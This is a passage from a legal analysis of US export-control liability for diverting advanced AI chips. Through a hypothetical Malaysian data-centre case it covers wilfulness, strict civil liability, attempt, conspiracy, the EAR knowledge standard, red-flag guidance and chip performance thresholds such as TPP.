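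The Iran embargo is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a different statute from ECRA. But ECRA's criminal paragraph repeats that Act's wording almost exactly, so courts will probably read it the same way.

Under this test, the reseller in the Johor case acts wilfully if it knows that the law forbids the sale, even if it has never heard of aggregate TPP. The usual evidence of that knowledge is concealment. In a footnote, the *Bryan* majority treated a man's use of straw purchasers as evidence that he knew his conduct was unlawful, and a prosecutor could make the same argument about a Singapore shell company. That inference would be weaker because companies also set up foreign subsidiaries to save tax or limit liability. A false statement about the end user would be better evidence.

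Even blatant concealment can fail to prove the required knowledge. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Doli Syarief Pulungan* (2009), the defendant had tried to send 100 riflescopes to Indonesia through Saudi Arabia. He lied to his business associates about the quantity and destination and was willing to pay $1,000 for scopes that shops sold for $700. He did so because his clients had told him about an American embargo on military exports to Indonesia, but the embargo had ended two years earlier.

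The government argued that the scopes needed a licence for another reason, because they were "manufactured to military specifications". To show that Pulungan knew this, prosecutors relied on a shop's web page, which said that the shop could not export the scopes. Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook pointed out that Amazon put a similar notice on a brand of orange chocolate. The court reversed the conviction, which had carried a 48-month prison sentence. Pulungan clearly believed he was breaking a law, but that law was no longer in force.

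*Pulungan* is a narrow precedent because the government had conceded that "willfully" in the Arms Export Control Act required knowledge of the legal rules, and the court declined to decide whether that was correct. According to SanctionLaw's *Seventh Circuit Makes Quick Work of Defendant's "Willfulness" Jury Instruction*, the same circuit later applied the looser *Bryan* test to a sanctions defendant.

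The opinion also contains a warning about secret classification for anyone drafting a capability trigger. The State Department told the manufacturer in 2003 that the scopes counted as military equipment, but it did not tell the public, and at trial its witness would not say what the specifications were. Easterbrook associated this secrecy with totalitarian governments. BIS publishes its chip thresholds, so a chip exporter would find it harder to plead ignorance.

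### Civil penalties without fault

An honest mistake is no defence to a civil charge. In August 1985 Iran Air ordered three American-made signal generators, used to test aircraft communications, from a supplier in Germany. The order asked for delivery to Frankfurt airport "for reforwarding to Tehran Iran". The airline flew them to Iran in October, and nobody obtained the required reexport licence. When the Commerce Department sought a penalty five years later, its administrative law judge dismissed the charge because the department had not shown that Iran Air knowingly broke the rules. The under secretary overruled him and imposed a $100,000 fine, then the maximum.

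In *Iran Air v. Kugelman*, the D.C. Circuit (1993) agreed with the under secretary that a company could be civilly liable for a violation it did not know about. The statute then in force made knowing and wilful violations criminal but mentioned no state of mind for civil penalties, and in 1980 the department had deleted the word "knowingly" from its rule on causing violations. The court nevertheless set the fine aside because the department had not explained why an inadvertent violation deserved the maximum, so Iran Air's lack of knowledge could still reduce its penalty.

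In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit applied strict liability under ECRA to a carrier. BIS had accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to blacklisted recipients in France and Pakistan. It alleged that FedEx's screening software missed any recipient whose name did not exactly match the list. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle and then sued, arguing that nobody can aid a violation without knowing about it. The court disagreed because Congress had required knowledge for the dealing offence and intent for the evasion offence, so it presumed that Congress had deliberately omitted both from the aiding provision.

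Both rulings rest partly on judicial deference. *Iran Air* relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and the Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. FedEx could sue only on the ground that the department had plainly exceeded its powers, so the judges did not have to decide whether strict liability was the best reading of ECRA. Still, the text favours the department, and Congress expressly kept the existing regulations in force when it passed ECRA.

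An innocent reseller in the Johor case becomes liable only at the March shipment. The opinion in *Iran Air* describes the case of William Dart. Officials at Los Angeles airport seized his high-technology equipment on its way to Czechoslovakia, and the department fined him $150,000 for an attempt. Both sides accepted that even a civil attempt requires knowledge or intent, and the administrative judge had found that Dart did not know he needed a licence. An official reversed that finding, but the D.C. Circuit threw out the penalty. On that reading, an exporter who doesn't know a licence is required owes nothing if officials stop the goods at the airport, but can owe a penalty once the aircraft has left.

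### Liability before shipment

An exporter with a guilty purpose can be liable months earlier. The general federal conspiracy statute, 18 U.S.C. 371, requires an overt act as well as an agreement, but a telephone call can be enough. The text of section 4819 includes no overt-act requirement, and the Supreme Court has held that the agreement alone is enough under other statutes that omit it.

Attempt requires more, because the "substantial step" must strongly confirm the intent to commit the crime. Asking for a price list would not normally qualify, but delivering crates to a freight forwarder with instructions to send them abroad would.

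The convictions in the Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Eugene You-Tsai Hsu* (2004) came from a sting in which no controlled item reached China. In May 2001 Eugene Hsu telephoned an American manufacturer of military encryption devices on behalf of an associate in China. An employee referred him to "Daniel Stevenson", a customs agent posing as a salesman through an undercover company. Hsu did not yet know that the export would be illegal. Stevenson told him so the next day, and again more than a dozen times over the following months.

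Hsu went ahead with a partner in Singapore and David Yang, a freight forwarder in California. Yang was to send two devices to Singapore, where the partner would forward them to China. Stevenson shipped the devices to Yang on 27 August, and officers arrested Hsu and Yang the next day, before the devices left the United States. A jury convicted both men of conspiracy and attempt under the arms export laws, and the court affirmed the convictions.

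Stevenson's warnings helped convict Hsu because they gave him the knowledge that "willfully" requires. They also weakened his entrapment claim, which in that circuit requires government overreach beyond offering an opportunity to commit a crime. ECRA now expressly allows the Commerce Department to set up companies for undercover investigations. The appeal in *Hsu* was mainly about entrapment and the vagueness of the regulations, so the case is weaker authority on where preparation ends and attempt begins. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit likewise affirmed convictions for conspiring and attempting to export ten thermal imaging cameras (opinion available on Leagle).

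In *Mousavi*, the court went further and treated an agreement to provide future services as both a violation and an attempt. That holding depends on the Iran regulations, which ban any "transaction or dealing in or related to" supplying Iran. Most licence requirements in the EAR apply only to an export, reexport or transfer, so a contract for chips is not usually a violation in itself. The dealing offence still covers much of the conduct before an export, because it applies to orders, purchases and negotiations by anyone who knows of the intended violation.

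A prosecutor can still choose the wrong charge. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Chi Kuok* (2012) concerned a citizen of Macau who spent two and a half years trying to buy American military communications equipment. According to Justia's summary of *United States v. Kuok* (2012), the court vacated one of his four convictions because the arms export law did not make it an offence to attempt to cause an export. ECRA probably avoids this problem because it makes causing a violation unlawful in itself and prohibits attempts at any violation.

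The evasion offence suits cases in which a buyer hides behind a false customer. In a case that reached the Tenth Circuit (2002), prosecutors charged Soussi over the purchase and export of 50 American trailers, alleging that the trailers were ultimately meant for Libya and that the deal was intended to evade the embargo. The paperwork named an English company, Oasis UK, but investigators learned that it was inactive and that a printer in Boulder, Colorado, had produced its stationery.

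The smuggling statute, 18 U.S.C. 554, applies to people with peripheral roles in a scheme. It covers anyone who buys, receives, conceals or sells goods before export, knowing that someone intends to export them unlawfully. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. A warehouse keeper in California who hides the Johor chips could commit this offence without ever speaking to the laboratory.

Officials can also stop the goods without convicting anyone. Under 22 U.S.C. 401, they may seize articles if they have probable cause to believe someone intends to export them illegally. The Foreign Enlistment Act 1870 similarly let a British minister hold a suspicious ship. ECRA also lets the Commerce Department detain controlled items, and search or seize vehicles and aircraft it believes are carrying goods for unlawful export.

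Civil sanctions law does not always require proof of arrival either. The Treasury's sanctions office fined a company called Epsilon for 39 shipments of car audio and video equipment to the United Arab Emirates. Mondaq's *DC Circuit Affirms OFAC's Broad Enforcement Authority on Exports to Iran* explains that in 2017 the D.C. Circuit held that the Treasury did not have to prove the goods reached Iran, only that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that they would end up there. But the court sent the findings on five of the shipments back to the agency because it had not justified them, according to US Trade Monitor's *Appeals Court Says That Actual Arrival In Iran Is Not Necessary* (2017).

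### The Johor case, stage by stage

The table assumes that the shipment to Malaysia needs a licence and that nobody has one. Except in the last two rows, it also assumes that the person concerned knows the plan and knows that it is unlawful.

| Basis for action | What the authorities must show | Earliest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | A wilful agreement between at least two people | January, when the laboratory and the shell company's director settle the plan |
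| Evasion | An action intended to evade the rules | January, if they set up the shell company as a disguise; otherwise the first later act of concealment |
| Dealing with knowledge | An order, purchase, sale or negotiation by someone who knows that a violation is intended | February at the latest, when the operator orders the chips |
| Attempt | Intent and a substantial step | February, if the order names a false end user; otherwise around the March shipment |
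| Smuggling (18 U.S.C. 554) | Buying, selling or hiding goods known to be for unlawful export | Between the February order and the March shipment |
| Seizure (22 U.S.C. 401) | Probable cause to believe that an unlawful export is intended | As soon as officials can identify the chips in California |
| Civil strict liability | An export without the required licence | March |

The authorities can bring any of the criminal charges before anyone has a working cluster, and most of them even if the chips never leave California. A crime under US export law requires wilful intent but often doesn't require a completed export. An exporter who unknowingly completes a forbidden shipment faces only civil liability, although a penalty of up to twice the value of the sale could ruin a small reseller.

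The statute requires at least an agreement, a deal or some other act, so intent alone is not an offence. An engineer who plans to buy H200s but tells nobody and does nothing has committed no offence.

### A decision made after delivery

The timing is harder to deal with if the operator is honest at first. Suppose the reseller obtains a licence for the March shipment, relying on the operator's written statement that the chips will stay in Johor and serve Malaysian customers. The statement is true when the operator signs it. In July a buyer from Shenzhen offers twice the market price for twenty servers, and the operator decides to sell.

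The March export remains lawful, because the reseller had a licence and nobody had a guilty purpose when the chips left. The operator's decision in July cannot change that, just as the jury in *Quincy* had to find that the plan was fixed before the *Bolivar* left Baltimore. But sending the servers to China without a licence is a new violation, an unlawful reexport, and intent can again create liability before the goods move. The operator and the buyer can be guilty of conspiracy as soon as they agree on the sale, and the operator may be guilty of attempt when it loads the servers onto a truck. This time, however, the goods are in Malaysia, where American customs officers cannot simply seize them.

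ECRA's duty to report changed facts also covers the change of mind itself. Anyone who has made a statement to the Commerce Department about a licence must give immediate written notice of any change of "material fact or intention". If the operator made its statement to the department, its silence in July is unlawful even before any server moves, and criminal if wilful. If it made the statement only to the reseller, which then repeated it in the licence application, the duty falls more clearly on the reseller, which may not know about the sale.

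The reseller is otherwise fairly safe. BIS could argue that it "caused" the reexport, a charge that requires no fault, but a licensed sale to a buyer who later changes his mind is a remote cause. In *Iran Air* the department apparently did not pursue even the German supplier, whose customer had named Tehran in the order. The reseller could become liable if it learns in August what happened and then agrees to repair the twenty servers, because the dealing offence also covers servicing an item after a known violation.

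The conclusion is hardest to defend when nothing moves. Suppose that in July the operator keeps the servers but decides to rent the whole cluster to the Beijing laboratory. Under BIS's old advice on renting out computing capacity, the operator could have fully intended this result and probably committed no export offence. Under the November 2026 rule on changes of end use, the same decision can lead to a crime. If a court held that ECRA does not authorise that part of the rule, the rental would no longer be a violation that the operator could wilfully commit, even though its purpose would be just as clear.

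## Knowledge of end use as a trigger

The operator in the last example knows exactly who its new tenant is. Suppliers often know less about how a customer will use their goods, yet most end-use controls depend on what the supplier knows. The EAR define "knowledge" more broadly than ordinary speech does.

### What counts as knowledge

The EAR's three-part definition of knowledge is in section 772.1. Its central phrase, "high probability", dates from 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement.

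The first is positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is "substantially certain to occur". The reseller in the Johor case has positive knowledge if the laboratory's engineers write to say they will log in from Beijing. The definition has to cover future events because the end use normally hasn't happened yet when the goods leave.

The second kind of knowledge is "awareness of a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will occur, though the definition gives no percentage. In this case, the reseller has no such message but believes that its customer's tenant is almost certainly a front for a Chinese company.

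Under the third part, the authorities may infer awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance" of facts. A reseller disregards a fact if it sees that the deposit came from a bank in Beijing and ships anyway. It avoids facts if it tells its sales staff never to ask who the tenant is.

The definition also treats "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of "know", although reason to know is usually a lower standard than knowledge. The EAR's wording suggests that a person must actually be aware of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur. But the definition lists only what knowledge "includes", so BIS could argue that the list is incomplete.

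Export Law Blog, discussing BIS charges against Amplifier Research, complains that the definition of knowledge does not settle when a company knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts. If a clerk sees the Beijing deposit and a manager who has never heard of it approves the sale, perhaps neither is aware of a high probability, even though the company's files contain all the evidence.

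### Comparison with wilful blindness

The definition resembles wilful blindness, a criminal-law doctrine under which courts treat people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it. The leading American statement of the doctrine is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers. Pentalpha had copied all but the cosmetic features of an SEB fryer. It chose an overseas model, knowing it would carry no US patent markings, and did not tell the attorney who evaluated its product that it was a copy. The Court held, with one dissent, that a jury could find from this evidence that Pentalpha had blinded itself to the patent.

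Under the U.S. Supreme Court's test for willful blindness, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. These requirements keep the doctrine narrower than recklessness or negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) observed that the Court's ruling could set the standard for every federal crime that requires knowledge.

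A reseller that strongly suspects the truth about the end use and ships anyway has "knowledge" under the EAR, because deliberate avoidance is only one way to prove awareness. Under *Global-Tech*, the same reseller would not be wilfully blind unless it had also done something to avoid finding out. Both standards require suspicion, so neither covers a reseller that never suspected anything, however careless it was.

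The difference matters most for licence requirements and civil penalties, because a criminal conviction under ECRA also requires wilfulness. A defendant charged with the dealing offence could still argue that the stricter *Global-Tech* test applies, since Congress wrote "knowledge" into the statute and an agency cannot broaden a crime through its own definition of the word.

### Turning knowledge into a licence requirement

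Part 744 of the EAR contains most of the end-use controls. They are often called "catch-all" controls because they can cover goods that no technical list restricts. For example, an older text of section 744.2, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 15*, requires a licence to export "any item subject to the EAR" to any country outside a listed group if the exporter knows at the time of export that the item will be used directly or indirectly in certain nuclear activities.

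A seller might need no licence to export an ordinary laboratory pump to a university abroad, but needs one if they learn that the university will pass it to a nuclear weapons programme. Two sellers could supply identical pumps to the same customer and have different obligations because only one of them knows the plan.

Other sections of Part 744 apply this method to missiles, to chemical and biological weapons and, in section 744.22, to military intelligence in certain countries. Section 744.6 restricts the support that Americans may knowingly give to such activities, even when they export nothing themselves. Section 744.24, the November 2026 rule on data centres, also depends on what the supplier knows.

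### Red flags

Customers rarely admit in writing that they plan a forbidden use, so BIS publishes lists of warning signs. Its "Know Your Customer" guidance tells exporters to look for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest goods may be going to a forbidden use, user or destination. The guidance states that it "does not change or interpret the EAR".

A red flag, such as a tenant with no website, does not by itself trigger a licence requirement. If the reseller notices the missing website and ships without asking about it, BIS can cite that decision as conscious disregard. If the reseller asks and gets a convincing answer, it has evidence that it was not aware of a high probability of a prohibited end use.

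How much a supplier must ask depends on the supplier. In its 2004 proposal, *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor*, BIS expected a more thorough inquiry from a manufacturer filling a special order than from a distributor of off-the-shelf equipment. A company installing a 1,000-chip cluster would presumably be closer to the manufacturer.

Even an explicit warning may not establish what a company knew. GW Thompson Law questions a case in which BIS relied on a tip-off from outside the company without saying whether the recipient had read it. A company does not learn anything from a message that nobody reads, but it is avoiding facts if it arranges for the warnings it receives to go unread.

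### Is-informed letters

Several sections of Part 744 also let BIS impose a licence requirement that does not depend on the exporter's knowledge. In an is-informed letter, BIS tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular item, destination or customer because there is an unacceptable risk of a forbidden use. From then on, the company needs the licence even if it believes the customer is harmless, because the government's assessment of the risk replaces the company's.

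In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the US government had told it to obtain licences for its A100 and H100 chips bound for China and Russia. BIS did not publish general rules on such chips until October. Direct notice also lets officials address one company at a time, as the Commerce Department did when it wrote to Anthropic in June 2026.

A letter binds only its recipient, so a competitor may keep selling a similar product until BIS writes to it too or amends the public rules. But a competitor that already knows of a forbidden end use cannot use the lack of a letter as a defence. If the recipient ships without a licence after getting the letter, the letter is strong evidence that it acted wilfully.

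### The May 2025 policy statement

In a policy statement on advanced chips dated 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) applied the catch-all controls to AI training. It named three activities that may need a licence, all of which involve training a model "for or on behalf of" a party headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

| Activity | What the person must know about the training | Johor example |
|---|---|---|
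| Exporting, reexporting or transferring chips to any party, such as a cloud provider | The provider will use the chips to train a model for such a party | The reseller ships the H200s, knowing that the operator will train the laboratory's model |
| Transferring, within one country, chips that a provider already has | The new user will train a model for such a party | The operator turns the cluster over to the shell company in May |
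| Support, contract work, services or employment by a US person | The activity will be used for such training, or may assist it | An American engineer keeps the training run going |

The sentence introducing the list also requires the person to know that the model will serve a military-intelligence end use or user, or one connected with weapons of mass destruction. Suppose the reseller knows that the Beijing laboratory is training a model to recommend shoes to online shoppers. The reseller knows who the training is for but has no reason to expect a military use, so the policy statement gives BIS little basis for demanding a licence.

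BIS also determined that access to advanced chips for training "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence and weapons uses in these countries, but potential is a much lower standard than high probability. The November 2026 rule avoids this problem by requiring knowledge of the computing power available to D:5 companies rather than proof of a military purpose.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the statement changed. Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025) called it a quiet expansion of the catch-all controls that might let BIS impute knowledge to cloud providers in some cases. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused, but New Guidance Elevates* (2025) went further, saying that the new guidance documents "confer" knowledge on exporters. That seems too strong. Public guidance can make it harder for a reseller to claim that it missed the significance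 of a hidden parent company, but it does not show who owns a particular tenant.

BIS also warned in the statement that it may add foreign parties to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, if they train models that could support military-intelligence or weapons uses for D:5 companies, even if they have committed no violation. A foreign operator could therefore lose its supply of American chips without anyone proving what it knew.

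### Eleven red flags and a 10-megawatt marker

BIS issued separate guidance on chip diversion the same day. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025), the guidance listed 11 new red flags and seven checks that suppliers should make. A supplier should be suspicious if it cannot establish where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, if a data centre will not confirm that it has the power and cooling to run the chips, or if a cloud provider does not affirm that none of its users is headquartered in China. WilmerHale reports that the list also includes large orders delivered to a residential address.

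One check suppliers should make is whether a data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced chips, because a site of that size or larger could provide a great deal of computing power for training. Exceeding 10 megawatts creates no licence requirement, but it calls for closer scrutiny. Under the guidance, a site's capability therefore determines how much effort a supplier should put into finding out the end use.

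The 10-megawatt marker is high compared with the later rule. If an H200 and its share of the server and cooling equipment draw about 1.5 kilowatts, 10 megawatts would support roughly 6,700 chips. On the same assumption, the 1,000 chips in Johor would need about 1.5 megawatts, and the November 2026 threshold of about 750 chips corresponds to just over 1 megawatt.

### Goods that may never have arrived

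A supplier's knowledge can make an export a violation before the customer does anything with the goods. The leading authority is the D.C. Circuit's *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2017), the car-audio case mentioned above. The Treasury had imposed a $4,073,000 penalty for goods worth about $3.4 million. The Treasury's rule prohibited exports to a third country by anyone with "knowledge or reason to know" that the goods were "intended specifically" for Iran.

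Epsilon argued that nobody exports goods "to Iran" until the goods arrive there. The court replied that a person has sent a birthday card once it is in the post, even if it has not arrived. It also relied on the EAR's definition of an export, which does not depend on arrival. On this reading, the violation was complete when Epsilon put the goods in transit with the necessary knowledge. A merchant who had only signed a contract with an Iranian business might be liable for an attempt.

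Judge Laurence Silberman objected that the Treasury had never clearly said whether goods had to arrive in Iran for the exporter to be liable. He imagined an exporter in Omaha who sends goods to a brother-in-law in Chicago for shipment to Iran, but the brother-in-law keeps the goods after taking legal advice. Silberman thought the majority's reading would still make the Omaha exporter liable, and that a future Treasury might reasonably disagree.

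The majority then had to decide what Epsilon had reason to know. Asra, Epsilon's Dubai distributor, advertised on its English-language website that it had ten years in the Iranian market and 150 sales agents in Iran, and every dealer it listed there was in Iran. Epsilon's website displayed some of the same photographs in a gallery labelled "Iran". A freight record from 2008 showed a package going from Epsilon's address to Asra's affiliate in Tehran. The court upheld the findings on the first 34 shipments and rejected Epsilon's argument that goods entering a distributor's general stock were exempt.

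The evidence on the last five shipments was different. In emails from that period, an Asra manager discussed opening a shop in Dubai, complained about a local competitor and worried whether the products would withstand the heat. An Epsilon co-owner promised him the Dubai market. The emails might have been a cover story, since they were all written after the Treasury's first subpoena. But the Treasury had not explained why it disbelieved them, so the court sent those five findings back, along with the calculation of the whole penalty.

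This decision offers little protection to a supplier that could have guessed the end use. The court held that Epsilon had reason to know information on a public website, and it required only "more than a scintilla" of evidence for the Treasury's findings. However, the court also had the copied photographs, which showed that somebody at Epsilon had seen the site. The case is therefore weaker authority against a supplier that never looked, especially under the EAR, whose definition of knowledge puts more emphasis on actual awareness.

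If the Johor reseller knows in March that the operator intends to send the servers on to Shenzhen, *Epsilon* suggests that the reseller has already made an unlawful export, even if the servers never leave Malaysia.

### Knowing the facts but not the rule

A company can know every relevant fact and still not know that the law forbids the transaction. In 2014 the United States imposed sanctions on Igor Sechin, the president of the Russian oil company Rosneft, but not on Rosneft itself. Sechin then signed eight contracts with Exxon on Rosneft's behalf. The Treasury treated his signatures as "services" from a blocked person and fined Exxon $2 million for receiving them.

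In *Exxon Mobil Corporation et al v. Mnuchin et al* (2019), Judge Jane Boyle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas cancelled the fine. Due process requires an agency to give fair notice of what its rules prohibit, so that a company acting in good faith can identify the standard with "ascertainable certainty". The regulations did not explain when a person receives a service. The White House had said that the sanctions targeted officials' personal assets and not the companies they managed, although other statements prohibited business with the officials. The Treasury did not publish an answer that clearly covered Exxon's conduct until August 2014, after the contracts were signed.

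The Treasury pointed to its 2013 answer about Burma, in which it had warned against contracts signed by a blocked minister. But it had also warned in its regulations that similar words might have different meanings in different sanctions programmes, so the judge refused to treat the Burma answer as notice about Russia. She held Exxon's failure to ask the Treasury against the company and called its decision risky, but did not think this outweighed the agency's lack of clarity.

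*Exxon* would not help a reseller that suspects its tenant is Chinese and declines to check, because that reseller is uncertain about a fact. It might help a reseller that knew the tenant was Chinese and relied on BIS's old advice about renting out computing power. When BIS claimed in May 2026 that its headquarters-based requirement had always covered some remote users, it gave earlier suppliers a similar argument. Their argument may be stronger, since the old advice came from the agency that now wants to enforce the rule. But *Exxon* is one trial judge's decision and does not bind other courts.

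### Suspicion and carelessness

The main criticism of the "high probability" standard is that it becomes a negligence standard in practice. Investigators review a transaction after they know how it ended, when a missing website or a strange bank transfer seems far more revealing than it did to a busy salesman. They can then infer that he was aware of the high probability when he may only have been careless.

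BIS gave the critics some support in its 2004 proposal to replace "high probability" with "more likely than not" and to judge exporters by what a reasonable person in their position would conclude. A reseller that saw a 60 per cent chance of a forbidden use would clearly have knowledge under the new wording but could dispute that under the old. BIS maintained that the new wording would not alter its policy, because companies in practice treated the two phrases alike. The reasonable-person test was the more serious change, because it could cover a reseller that had suspected nothing. Law firms were still quoting the "high probability" wording in 2025, so BIS evidently did not adopt the revision.

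Enforcement may be moving in the same direction without a new definition. In July 2025 BIS imposed a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems, as part of a $140 million settlement that included a guilty plea. Michael Huneke, a partner at Hughes Hubbard, described the case in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement* (2025) as the first significant corporate one to rest on awareness of a high probability instead of actual knowledge. But he also mentioned that Cadence employees in China had tried to evade the controls, so the case is a poor example of punishing mere carelessness.

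The reply to the critics is that requiring proof of actual intent would reward suppliers for not asking questions. If the reseller asks who owns the Singapore company and learns that the Beijing laboratory does, it must give up the sale or apply for a licence, but if it doesn't ask, it can ship and later claim ignorance. *Willful Blindness and Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (Blackman, 2011) quotes a related point from the Supreme Court's opinion in *Global-Tech*, that defendants should not escape liability by shielding themselves from clear evidence of critical facts.

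That reply justifies liability for a supplier that suspected the truth, but not for one that suspected nothing. The existing definition makes this distinction in its wording, but much depends on how readily officials infer suspicion from a file. The 2004 proposal would have reduced the risk for honest suppliers through a safe harbour. It would have protected an exporter that investigated its red flags, reported the results before shipping, and obtained BIS's agreement that it had resolved them. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. Without that protection, a supplier can record the answers to its honest inquiries, but it cannot be sure that BIS will believe them.

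## Capability thresholds for chips

A rule based on a chip's speed avoids arguments about what the supplier believed. The March shipment to Johor needs a licence because the H200 exceeds a published number and Malaysia is on a list of countries. An official can check both facts against the data sheet and the delivery address, without reading the reseller's emails. Arms treaties similarly limit missiles by range and payload, and the withdrawn American control on model weights covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

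### How BIS measures a chip

BIS gives every type of controlled item a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, whose thresholds the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) printed in full in January 2025. The main measure is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and these operations make up most of the computation in training a model. The formula doubles the figure because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the input numbers. A chip can typically process twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers per second, so multiplying by bit length makes the two rates comparable. If different bit lengths give different results,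 the highest one counts.

Nvidia advertises about 1,979 trillion operations per second for the server version of the H100 at 16 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip some of the zeros in the data. BIS excludes sparsity, and without it the rate is about 989 trillion operations, or 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates, per second. TPP is therefore 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,830. The H200 has the same TPP because it uses the same processor, with larger and faster memory. The 1,000 chips in Johor have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, above the 12 million threshold for rented computing power.

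Paragraph 3A090.a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 if its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced processing silicon. The H100's silicon measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4.

Without the density test, a buyer could order many small, fast chips, each below 4,800, and connect them. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 200 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 10, so paragraph a covers it. A chip with the same TPP spread over 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5 and is not covered. Paragraph 3A090.b places lighter restrictions on chips of middling performance and density.

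The definition depends on purpose only for chips with a TPP below 4,800, which are exempt if they are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". At 4,800 or above, purpose does not affect classification, although it can affect which licence exceptions are available.

### Supercomputers

The EAR also set a threshold for whole machines, defining a "supercomputer" as a computing system that can theoretically reach 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The volume limit separates a single dense machine from computers scattered across a large site.

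This capability threshold works together with a knowledge trigger in section 744.23, which requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that certain items are going into a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country. The provision first applied only to China and Macau, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended it to all D:5 countries.

The definition suits weather forecasting and weapons simulation better than AI because it counts only 64-bit and 32-bit calculations, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. An H200 peaks at about 67 trillion calculations per second at either 64 or 32 bits, so 1,000 of them reach 67 petaflops, well short of both limits. The Johor cluster would therefore not qualify as a supercomputer even if it were in Beijing, although each of its chips has more than three times the TPP needed for 3A090.a.

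### Thresholds and the chips made to fit them

The October 2022 version of 3A090 controlled chips that met two conditions. A chip had to score at least 4,800 on a performance measure much like TPP. It also had to exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*). The second condition mattered because training a large model requires thousands of chips to share their results constantly. Nvidia's A100 only just met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processor but a slower link, and then slowed the H100's link to make the H800.

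BIS concluded that chips outside the 2022 rule could train models nearly as well as the chips the rule controlled. In October 2023 it dropped the link-speed condition and introduced the present thresholds. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP of 2,368 was just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was below another.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
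|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,830 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,830 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), but its memory was faster. Memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model is answering questions, and TPP does not measure it. In April 2025 the US government notified Nvidia directly that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, instead of publishing a new threshold. The notice also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or link speed.

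By then BIS had also tried to limit quantity. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, required licences worldwide and allocated most countries 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country that had used its allocation could be refused more chips even if every buyer was honest. Eighteen favoured countries faced lighter rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Chipmakers argued that the limits could push other countries towards Chinese suppliers. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes a European Commission spokesman complaining of "second-tier status".

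Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinded the earlier rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS went back to its earlier lists of restricted countries and added five more, including Malaysia. No country reached an enforced cap, so the episode provides no evidence of whether quantity limits reduce diversion.

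The January 2026 policy kept the TPP threshold of 4,800 and added a second, higher one. BIS now reviews applications to send chips from the United States to China case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Federal Register (2026) names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS evidently set the TPP limit to fit an existing chip. Nvidia's later B200, at about 36,000, is far above the limit.

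A quantity limit also returned, this time linked to American sales. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If 400,000 H200s have been shipped for American use, up to 200,000 can go to China and Macau.

The policy is oddly generous to buyers in China. The reseller could get case-by-case review if it applied to ship H200s from California to the Beijing laboratory, but the January text called for a presumption of denial if it applied to ship the same chips to the laboratory's subsidiary in Johor.

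### The presumption on foundries

A threshold is harder to apply before the chip is finished. Foundries manufacture chips to other companies' designs, and separate packaging firms often enclose the silicon afterwards. A shell company could order silicon that it describes as a modest processor, then have a packaging firm combine several pieces into a chip that exceeds the limits. The foundry may not find out, because its contract may forbid it from analysing the design file.

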